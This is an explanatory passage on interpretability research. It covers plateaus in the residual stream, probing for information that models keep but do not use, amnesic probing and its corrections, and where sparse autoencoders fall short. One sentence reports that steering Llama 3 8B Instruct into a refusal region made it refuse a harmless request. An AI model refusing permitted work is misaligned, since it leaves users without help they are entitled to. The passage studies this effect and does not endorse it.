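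Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters respond to gradual changes in an activation. They took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and recorded each pair's activation vectors, A and B, at the last position after the first layer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final-layer vector moved. In trained models, the final-layer vector typically moved little at first, jumped near the middle and then moved little again. The jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. In models with random weights, the vector moved at a nearly constant rate as α increased, so training creates the plateaus on either side of the jump.

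Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat stretches as stable regions that correspond to differences in meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve jumped when two prompts about a house ended in "very" and "in", but was almost straight when the last words were "mist" and "dust". They conclude that the second pair lies within one region. But they divided each curve by its own value at α = 1, so a straight line shows that the output changes at a steady rate, not that the total change is small. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

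In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2's next-token distribution changed sharply only after they had replaced more than 40% of the original activation vector. They measured the change by KL divergence, which they warn may make plateaus look flatter. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in probabilities, so even a network without error correction would produce a flat start. They obtained similar results with ordinary distances in the last layers, though the sharp changes were less concentrated there.

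### Directions that matter more than others

The effect of moving an activation vector also depends on the direction. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to moving a vector toward another real activation vector than to moving it in a random direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) then examined the choice of baseline. They moved vectors at layer 6 by distances of up to 101, while the average distance between two real activation vectors was about 82. According to a later note on the original report, baseline effects may explain much of the difference in sensitivity.

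Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a more careful comparison. They built candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". At layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, they rotated activation vectors toward a direction without changing their length, and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer had changed by a set amount. They did the same for mixtures of two directions. If a perturbation has components a₁ and a₂ along the two directions, their model says that its effect depends on

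w₁|a₁|^q + w₂|a₂|^q,

where w₁ and w₂ are the sensitivities to each direction. At q = 2, mixtures have as much effect as single directions after adjusting for these sensitivities. If q is greater than 2, mixtures have less effect. Error correction in superposition should produce this second pattern, since interference is a mixture of many features while a real signal lies along one. There is also a reason why q = 2 would not be enough. The effect would then be a quadratic function, which cannot single out more directions than the layer has dimensions.

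Across 318 pairs of candidate directions, the median q was 2.30, compared with 2.02 for random directions and for differences between unrelated prompts. Five other models also had values above 2 for the candidate directions. The effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, a perturbation that mixes them equally must be 2^(1/2 − 1/q) times as large as one along a single direction to leave the plateau. At q = 2.3, that is about 5% larger, compared with 41% if each direction had a completely separate threshold.

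The measured q may be too low because the candidate directions only approximate the model's features. In a small network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found q between 3 and 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions were moderately misaligned. In preliminary searches, they also found directions with high q that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high q is not enough to identify a feature.

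### Compression near real activations and stretching between them

Plateaus show compression around one activation vector. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, also measured stretching between vectors. They drew a circle through two activation vectors, passed its points through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved as the angle changed. The output moved slowly near each vector from real text and faster between them, forming a barrier that pairs of synthetic vectors with similar statistics generally lacked. In models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, barrier height distinguished real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

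Crossing such a boundary can change what a model does. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one region for refusals and another for compliance. Moving the activation vector at a single token position into the refusal region made the model refuse a harmless request.

These results fit the theory of error correction but do not establish it. A model that handles ordinary text well must treat many similar inputs alike, so it should have flat regions whether or not its features are in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect general robustness learned in training. The evidence also varies between models. Janiak and colleagues call Gemma a notable exception to their results, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating vectors.

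A plateau also does not show that a difference has disappeared from the model's complete state. Most of these experiments measure the result in a late layer or the next-token distribution, and the key–value cache may still carry the difference to later tokens.

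## Information the activations keep but the model does not use

A difference in features that leaves the model's complete state unchanged cannot affect anything the model does later. Many differences that do change the state also have no effect, because the later computation does not depend on them.

Let h be the model's complete state and g(h) everything the model computes from it afterwards, including replies to later messages. Two states h and h′ are equivalent if g(h) = g(h′) or, for a model that samples its output, if every output has the same probability under h as under h′. A distinction between feature configurations is preserved if it changes the activations, readable if a specified kind of decoder can detect it, and used if it changes the later output. A distinction must be preserved in the complete state to be used, but it can be preserved or readable without being used.

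### A direction that the next layer ignores

In the example of three directions in a plane, the entries of h are h₁ = f₁ − (f₂ + f₃)/2 and h₂ = (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃). Suppose the next layer computes y = ReLU(h₁), and nothing else depends on h. The configurations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) give the activation vectors (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2). A probe that checks the sign of h₂ distinguishes them, but y is 1/2 for both.

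The next layer, with weight matrix U, receives Uh = UWf. Two configurations give it the same input exactly when their difference lies in the null space of UW, which contains the null space of W and may be larger. Here U = [1, 0]. The null space of W is the line of multiples of (1, 1, 1), while the null space of UW is a plane that contains this line and (0, 1, −1). On/off features can produce seven activation vectors, but these give only five values of h₁. ReLU maps the negative values to zero, which leaves three values of y.

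Exact equivalence, where two different activations produce the same output, is probably rare in a transformer. Skip connections carry a direction past any layer that does not use it, so every later layer would have to leave it unused too. In practice, saying that a model does not use a distinction means that the output changes by less than some tolerance ε. This approximate equivalence is not transitive, so it does not sort states into classes. The outputs for h and h′ may differ by less than ε, and so may those for h′ and h″, while those for h and h″ differ by almost 2ε. A series of changes that are each below ε can therefore add up to a different answer.

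### Unused on one input and used on another

Suppose h = (f₁, f₂), where f₁ is 1 if a text is in French and f₂ is 1 if the user asks what language it is in. Let the output be

y = ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1).

The output y equals f₁ when f₂ = 1 and 0 when f₂ = 0, so the language (f₁) affects y only when the input contains the question (f₂ = 1). A researcher who changes f₁ only on inputs without the question will see no effect. If 1% of test inputs contain the question, changing f₁ across the whole test set affects only 1% of outputs, which is easy to mistake for noise.

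A distinction is unused on every admissible input only if it has no effect for any values that the other features can take. f₁ is unused in this sense if no user ever asks about the language, but the model uses it once some do, even though its weights are the same. In a chatbot, the question may also come in a later message. In that case, two states that lead to the same reply now are not equivalent, because they would lead to different replies later.

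### Removing a property from BERT

A probe can show that a property can be read from the activations, but as Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may never use it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model became at its task. The model was BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides.

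Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. If the classifier reads the direction θ, the method replaces every activation vector h with

h − θ(θ·h)/‖θ‖²,

which has no component along θ. It then trains a new classifier on the changed vectors, removes that direction too, and continues until a classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common class.

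One control removed the same number of random directions, to check whether any change of that size would do as much damage. The other gave the model back the correct value of the property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property could explain the damage.

Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. After removal from the final layer, the results were:

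| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
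| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the roughly 59% achieved by always guessing the most common class, but removing this information did not reduce the model's word accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much removing a property reduced word accuracy (p = 0.87), though six is a small sample.

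The phrase-boundary experiment shows only that BERT made no measurable use of this information in the final layer when the word it had to predict was visible. BERT did use some of it under other conditions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal. Removing phrase starts lowered it by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removal from some middle layers also had an effect.

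### Corrections to the removal method

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties in the table. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. Removing grammatical relations reduced word accuracy to 8.7%, but removing equally many random directions reduced it to 4.7%. By the original criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

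The random control was probably too severe. BERT's activation vectors have 768 entries, and the rerun removed 779 directions. That many random directions almost surely span the entire space, so removing them leaves nothing. The classifiers' directions overlap, so removing them erases less. In the version with hidden words, removing 738 of them reduced the rank of the activations by only 425.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average activation of all other classes to the average activation of that class. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. For grammatical relations, each method removed 41 directions. Word accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE, while removing random directions lowered it by less than half a percentage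 point. Removing the two part-of-speech properties also had a larger effect than removing random directions.

So BERT does use all three properties, but the original method greatly exaggerated the effect for grammatical relations, giving 87 points instead of 7 to 15. The new figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that repeated runs gave similar results. They did not retest phrase boundaries, the clearest example of readable but unused information, because they could not obtain the data.

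All three methods target linearly readable information, and later layers may be able to use what is left. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers cannot create information about the input, so the removal must have left some part-of-speech information in place.

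For example, suppose one class has the activation vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the other has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the two vectors in each class are equally common. Both classes have the average (0, 0), so mean projection has no direction to remove. But ReLU(h₁ − h₂) + ReLU(h₂ − h₁) is 0 for the first class and 2 for the second, so a single later layer can separate them perfectly.

### Grammatical number in BERT

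In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on a task that a model cannot solve without using grammatical number. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies". It does this well, so it must use the number of the subject. The researchers wanted to know which encodings of number BERT uses, out of those a probe can read. They call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only a probe does.

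Linear probes could read the grammatical number (singular or plural) of nouns and visible verbs almost perfectly at every layer. At the position of a hidden verb, the probes could not read number at first, but it became readable over about the first seven layers. Lasri and colleagues then used iterative nullspace projection to remove number at either the noun or the hidden verb, one layer at a time. Removing it at the noun reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and removing it at the verb reduced accuracy only after layer 9. They conclude that the information moves from the noun to the verb between layers 3 and 8.

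In the last layers, the noun's number was therefore still readable at the noun but no longer affected the choice of verb. BERT had already used the information in earlier layers. The copy that remained at the noun could still matter for another task, such as predicting the noun itself.

Nouns and verbs also encoded number in separate subspaces. The probe directions for the two were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly orthogonal later. Removing the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from a hidden verb, had little effect. This also controls for side effects, because it shows that removing number directions does not by itself ruin the model's performance.

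When Lasri and colleagues blocked attention from the verb's position to the noun over a range of layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. Blocking attention from all positions to the noun reduced it by up to 40 points, so most of the information about the noun's number must have reached the verb's position through other words. Blocking attention in a single layer had almost no effect, because the information could still travel through the other layers.

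### What random networks make readable

A probe can even detect a combination of features that the network was never trained to compute. Hänni and colleagues prove this for a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no offsets. If the inputs are on/off features and only a few are active at once, a wide enough layer makes the AND of every pair linearly readable, which for 1,000 features means 499,500 pairs.

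A probe can read f₁ AND f₂ by taking the average output of the neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracting the average output of those whose weights have opposite signs. Suppose the weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and no other feature is active. If only one feature is active, both groups have an average output of about 0.40, because the weight on the inactive feature doesn't affect the output. If both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, so the averages are about 0.80 and 0.33. The difference is about 0.47 when both features are active and 0 otherwise.

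Other active features add random error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m as the width m grows. The proof constructs the probe from the layer's weights, so it does not guarantee that a probe trained on limited data would find the same solution.

If a probe can read two features and their AND, it can also read whether exactly one of them is active (their XOR), because

f₁ XOR f₂ = f₁ + f₂ − 2(f₁ AND f₂).

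Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a 2024 finding by Marks that linear probes can read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models. For example, a probe might detect texts that are in French or mention a dog, but not both, even if the model has no use for that category. A useful check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. If it does equally well there, its success is no evidence that training produced the combination. A better result on the trained network would still not show that later layers use the combination.

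### Tests on newer models

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the 2024 model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told it to respond incorrectly to factual statements, labeling true ones "False" and false ones "True". They used an existing linear probe for truth and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which reconstructed the activations only approximately. They ranked these features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

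They then removed features from the activations. Removing 16 that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing 54 shared features reversed 27%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12% versus 8.5%.

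The shared features had an advantage because the selection favored features that affect the output. The result for the features closest to the probe's direction is more informative. They had little effect on the answers, although removing them changed the probe's reading about five times as much. But when Tiwari and colleagues also took into account how active each feature was, 16 features chosen from the probe alone reversed 17.6% of answers, so the earlier result does not mean that most of what the probe reads is unused.

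Probe accuracy also does not reliably show where a model uses information. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. Intervening along a related direction had its largest effect at layer 5.

*Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that, in several models that take spoken input, a probe could read information about prosody (features of speech such as intonation) from a late layer, but the models' answers reflected only part of it. Moving the activation vector from the average for one class toward the average for another shifted the output toward the second class's answer. The later layers can therefore respond to this direction, but naturally occurring differences affect the answers less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

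### What an intervention must show

To show that a model uses a distinction, an intervention must change that distinction and little else, and the output must change as a result. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) separately measures an intervention's completeness, which is how fully it changes the target property, and its selectivity, which is how well it leaves other properties alone. The paper combines the two using their harmonic mean, so an intervention with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.5 scores 0.64. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective but scores zero because its completeness is zero. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that a more powerful intervention may be more complete but also cause more unintended changes to other properties.

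When features are correlated, removing a direction can make it seem that the model uses a distinction it ignores. Suppose h₁ is 1 if a text is in French, h₂ is 1 if it contains accented letters, and the later computation uses only h₂. French texts often contain accents, so a classifier for French may weight h₁ and h₂ equally, with θ = (1, 1). For a French text without accents, the removal step changes (1, 0) to (1/2, −1/2). The output changes because h₂ has changed, even though the model doesn't use h₁. Comparing this result with the effect of removing random directions would not reveal the mistake, since those removals are unlikely to change h₂ as much.

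Redundancy can instead make information that the model uses appear unused. If h₁ and h₂ both equal 1 when a text is in French, and the output is the smaller of 1 and h₁ + h₂, setting either entry to zero leaves the output at 1. Only setting both to zero changes the output and shows that the model uses the information. For a similar reason, blocking attention in a single layer of BERT did not affect verb agreement.

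A more direct test, suggested by the definition of equivalence, is to record the state for another admissible input that differs only in the property, substitute it for the original state, and compare the outputs. This avoids activations that no text could produce. Mishra and colleagues showed that steering usually produces such activations. Inputs that differ only in the property are hard to find, however. "The boy" and "the boys" differ in number but also in their tokens, so a change in the output could have another cause. Testing many varied pairs, along with control pairs that differ in other ways, can make this less likely.

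Showing that a model does not use a distinction is harder than showing that it does. One clean intervention that changes the output is enough to show that the model uses the distinction on that input. To show that the model never uses it, one would have to remove every copy of it, including those that only a nonlinear decoder can read, and test inputs on which other features might cause the model to use it.

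## Limits of the observer and limits of the model

Researchers who study a model rarely record its complete state. They usually record some neurons, one layer or one position, or replace the activations with a simplified reconstruction. If two feature configurations produce the same record, the model's complete states may also be identical. In that case, the model has lost the distinction between the configurations, which is a representational limit. The states may instead differ in something the record leaves out. This is a measurement limit, and the difference may still affect the model's behavior.

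### Recording part of the state

Let h be the complete state, g(h) the later output and y = Mh the observer's record. The matrix M has one row for each recorded number. Recording three neurons, for example, requires three rows, each with a 1 in the column for one neuron and 0s elsewhere.

If the model aliases f and f′, then Wf = Wf′ and therefore MWf = MWf′, so the record aliases them too. The same holds for nonlinear records, because any function of h gives the same value for the same h.

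Configurations that give the same record can still have different activations. Two configurations f and f′ give the same record when f − f′ lies in the null space of MW, which contains the null space of W and is usually larger. Suppose h = (f₁, f₂), where the features are again "in French" and "mentions a dog", so different configurations always give different activations. Suppose also that the observer sees only the first coordinate, so M = [1, 0], while the next layer computes ReLU(h₂). A French text that mentions a dog and one that doesn't both give the record 1, but the outputs are 1 and 0, and no analysis of the record could explain the difference.

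Real records omit much more than one coordinate. Even a full residual vector at one position is a tiny part of the complete state, which includes the key–value cache. Noise can also hide a difference in a partial record that would be clear in the full one. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1, two vectors differ by 0.01 in each of 4,096 entries. A decoder that uses every entry almost never mistakes one vector for the other, but one that uses only 100 entries does so 31% of the time.

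### Four cases

An observer may also know things that never enter the model's state, such as who wrote a prompt. This gives four cases for a pair of configurations:

| | The model's complete states differ | The model's complete states are the same |
|---|---|---|
| The observer can tell the pair apart | h = (f₁, f₂) and the record is f₁. One text is in French and the other is not. | A tester copies a user's request word for word. The observer knows which copy came from the tester. |
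| The observer cannot tell the pair apart | h = (f₁, f₂) and the record is f₁. Both texts are in French, but only one mentions a dog. | h = f₁ − f₂ and the record is h. One text has both properties and the other has neither. |

The top right case is impossible if the observer's record is a function of h. For it to occur, the observer needs another source of information, such as the tester's notes or, in a toy experiment, the feature values the experimenter generated.

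Observers who know the input can assume the model has information it lacks. Suppose a user asks for metric units at the start of a long conversation, and the chat program later drops that message to save space. If the model then answers in miles, someone reading the full log may conclude that it ignored the request. But the model would have been in the same state if the dropped message had asked for miles.

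An observer with the weights and the exact input can recompute any activation, so better records can remove a measurement limit. Removing a representational limit requires different weights, higher precision or an input that contains the missing information.

### Sparse autoencoders as observers

Sparse autoencoders are the main practical case. They usually work on the activation vector at one layer and position, which is what h means in this part. An encoder computes a list z of mostly zero values, called latents, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the activation vector:

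ĥ = b + Dz,  e = h − ĥ.

The columns of D are the learned directions (together called the dictionary), b is a learned offset, and e is the reconstruction error. An observer who studies only z or ĥ ignores e, but the model's later layers receive all of h, including e.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three feature directions in a plane. The encoder computes ReLU(Wᵀh), so it measures each feature by projecting the activation vector h onto that feature's direction. For feature values f = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), h is about (0.3, 0.17) and the latents are (0.3, 0, 0), so the encoder underestimates the first feature and misses the other two.

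Both kinds of limit contribute to this loss. The configurations (0.4, 0.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) have the same activation vector because they differ by 0.3 in every entry, so no later layer can respond to them differently and no observer of h can distinguish them. The configuration (0.3, 0, 0) has a different activation vector, (0.3, 0), but the encoder gives it the same latents as the other two. An observer who sees only the latents loses this distinction, but the model does not. For example, a next layer that computes ReLU(h₂) would output 0.17 for (0.4, 0.2, 0) and 0 for (0.3, 0, 0).

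Board games provide a clearer test in trained networks, because the rules determine the state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues on a transformer trained on chess moves. Linear probes on its activations scored 0.98 on a measure of how well they detected board properties, while the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 given the same activations. The activations therefore contained board information that the autoencoders missed.

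### What reconstructions leave out

Researchers sometimes call the reconstruction error "dark matter". The usual measure of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e divided by the total variance of the activations. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted this fraction as

0.186 + 2.708·N^(−0.317),

where N is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. It never falls below 18.6%, but this limit is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they measured.

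The error also has structure. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear function of h predicted the error vector with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the autoencoder. Predictions of its squared length had an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The error may include rare features, features that are active too often for a sparse description, and curved structures that a few straight directions approximate poorly. Some autoencoders are also trained with a penalty on the size of the latents, which makes them underestimate the strength of features they correctly identify.

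A small unexplained fraction can still hide a large error. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take extremely large values at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can therefore account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Let w be this direction's share. If the autoencoder reconstructs the direction almost perfectly, then

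unexplained fraction outside this direction ≈ total unexplained fraction / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the multiplier 1/(1 − w) is about 890. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

That remainder contained nearly all the information needed for four text classification tasks. Classifiers had an average accuracy of 86.2% with the full activations, 86.3% without the dominant direction, and 38.7% with only that direction. The model still uses the direction to control attention, but a good reconstruction of it is little evidence that an autoencoder preserves the content of a text.

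In a 2026 report described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues compared variance with behavior more directly. They split the activation vector for a concept into a part made of directions that affect the model's word choices and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector put that other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The models are proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

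### Running the model on reconstructions

To measure the behavioral effect of the error, researchers replace h with ĥ and let the later layers continue from there. A common score is the share of the loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_rec) / (L₀ − L),

where L is the model's normal prediction loss, L_rec is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss after removing the activation altogether. The score depends on how one removes it. Suppose L = 3.0 and L_rec = 3.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 11, the score is 97.5%. If replacing it with its average raises the loss only to 5, the score is 90%, although the reconstruction is the same.

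In Engels and colleagues' tests, the linearly predictable part of the error and the rest each raised the model's loss in proportion to its length. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on activations without the dominant direction, then added that direction back to the reconstruction. This reduced the added loss by up to 44% with the same number of active latents. Part of the damage from ordinary autoencoders therefore came from how they handled this direction, not from a general limit on sparse descriptions.

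An average loss can hide a failure on a particular task. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images. Replacing the activations at all image tokens reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing them at every token, including the text, reduced accuracy almost to chance and made the model's answers incoherent. The suggested cause is that the autoencoder was trained mostly on image captions and simple instructions, while the test used harder multiple-choice questions.

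A reconstruction can also improve performance. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) used crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that learns a shared list of latents for two or more sets of activations. All 48 variants increased the share of correct tool calls by a model trained with reinforcement learning to use tools. The improvement was almost unrelated to the size of the reconstruction error (r = 0.08, 95% interval −0.21 to 0.36). The reconstruction may remove noise that interferes with the task. But a faithful copy would have left performance unchanged, so the improvement is also evidence that the crosscoders changed something the model uses.

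Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how well one can predict the effect of changing several latents at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one location in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Errors in the predicted sign of the effect had correlations of −0.11 to −0.01 with the reconstruction's unexplained variance, and 0.27 to 0.43 with a direct measure of how much of the joint effect the latents' separate effects left unexplained.

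Even when a model is described in terms of latents, much of its computation may pass through the reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues cite Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who traced paths from input to output through 10 million latents in an 18-layer model. Weighted by strength, 39% of the paths passed through reconstruction errors. In another kind of circuit analysis, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that removing such errors from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. These figures and the unexplained variance measure different things, so they cannot be converted into one another.

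### Good reconstructions with the wrong features

A perfect reconstruction guarantees that ĥ has lost nothing, but the latents may still be misleading. For any number x,

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

An autoencoder with two latents for each dimension, one for positive and one for negative values, can reconstruct every activation vector exactly. At width 4,096, this takes 8,192 latents, and their directions do not depend on what the model has learned. Only the sparsity requirement rules out this solution, because up to 4,096 latents can be active at once.

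Sparsity can produce misleading latents. Suppose the perpendicular directions w₁ and w₂ represent "mentions an animal" and "mentions a dog". Every text that mentions a dog also mentions an animal, so h is 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂. An autoencoder with the latent directions w₁ and w₁ + w₂ reconstructs all three with at most one active latent, while the original directions need two for texts about dogs. The first latent is then active for cats and horses but not for dogs, an effect called absorption. An observer who watches only the first latent would conclude that a text about a dog does not mention an animal, although the full list of latents still contains that information.

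Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma-2-2B from work by Chanin and colleagues. One latent detected words beginning with S but was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Turning off the latent for "short" lowered the score of the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. Turning off any other latent changed it by no more than 0.5.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a general rule that explains such cases. In an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. It could therefore not contain both a latent for "dog" and one that is active for every animal. Trained autoencoders satisfied Dorrell's conditions on their training data, but increasingly violated them on data less similar to it.

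In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared how well autoencoders reconstruct artificial data with how well they recover the features that generated it. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once, and gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. But when all features were equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%.

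They also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping each latent's direction close to a random starting direction. These scored almost as well as normal ones on automatic tests of interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and on a test of editing facts (0.73 versus 0.72). The loose constraint weakens this comparison, because a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a target perpendicular to the starting one. Shi and colleagues add that another test, which edits a model's choice between two names, clearly separated trained dictionaries from random ones.

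The latents that seem most important may also depend on the autoencoder's random starting values. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. Forty-seven of the top 50 had no match in a second training run. Many of these latents jointly reconstructed the dominant direction, and their other components cancelled out. For example, contributions of (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0), but removing one leaves 0.5 or −0.5 in the second entry, where the sum had 0. The resulting rise in loss comes from the decomposition and does not show that the model uses a corresponding feature.

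The ranking also hid latents that did affect behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked. With the same autoencoders, it worked in 31.9% of cases after they excluded the latents that overlapped with the dominant direction.

### What recovery theorems assume

Recovering features involves two separate problems. One must find the feature values for each activation vector and, if the feature directions are unknown, learn those too.

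With known directions, the standard guarantee is a stronger form of the spark condition. For every z with at most 2s nonzero entries, the dictionary must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

with δ less than 1. Like the spark condition, this gives any two configurations with s active features different activation vectors. It also guarantees a minimum distance between the vectors, relative to the difference in features.

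Checking every combination of directions is not feasible for a large dictionary, so Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require the condition only for combinations of latents that occur in the data. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents.

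To identify the dictionary as well, they assume that latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In particular, any latent must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share. The features "dog" and "animal" violate this assumption, because two texts that both mention a dog also both mention an animal. When the assumptions do hold, separate training runs find nearly the same latents, but the runs could still all be wrong about which properties the model encodes.

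Cui and colleagues prove that a simple autoencoder recovers the true features as they become extremely sparse, so that two are almost never active together. The proof assumes that no two feature directions have a positive overlap. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can satisfy this, which allows 8,192 features in a layer of width 4,096, so the theorem does not cover a layer of that width with a million features.

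They also state that the true directions minimize reconstruction error at any level of sparsity when those directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, even if the autoencoder has spare latents. This cannot be right in general. Suppose three feature directions form an equilateral triangle in a plane. Four latents along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every vector exactly, but latents along the true directions reconstruct only half of the activation vector for the feature values (1, 1, 0).

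Experiments can show which of the two problems causes a failure. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with new combinations of familiar features. An algorithm that searched for the best sparse description of each vector recovered the features almost perfectly when given the true directions, but not when given the autoencoder's directions. The activations were the same in both cases, so they contained the information needed to recover the features. The main problem was that the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions.

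### Telling the two limits apart

Suppose two inputs differ in some feature but give the same record. To find out why, one can first hold the record fixed and vary the rest of the state. Let h be the complete state for one input and h′ the state for another. If the record is y = Mh and the rows of M are linearly independent, the matrix P = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹M keeps only the recorded part of a state. The combined state

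h* = Ph + (I − P)h′

has the same record as h and takes everything else from h′. If M records certain neurons, this means copying all other neurons from the second run. One then compares g(h*) with g(h), using the same later inputs and random numbers.

In the example with h = (f₁, f₂) and the record f₁, let h = (1, 0) and h′ = (1, 1). The combined state h* is (1, 1). The record is still 1, but the output ReLU(h₂) changes from 0 to 1, so the record leaves out something that affects the output. When two inputs already have the same record, as here, h* equals h′. Such pairs are the best test because they involve no artificial state.

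For a sparse autoencoder, one can keep the reconstruction of one input and replace its error with the error from another, but the encoder may return different latents for the new vector. In the plane example, the vectors (0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.4) each activate only the first latent, and the second vector has the error (0, 0.4). Adding this error to the first vector gives (0.3, 0.4), which also activates the second latent at about 0.2. One therefore has to run the encoder again and discard cases in which the latents have changed.

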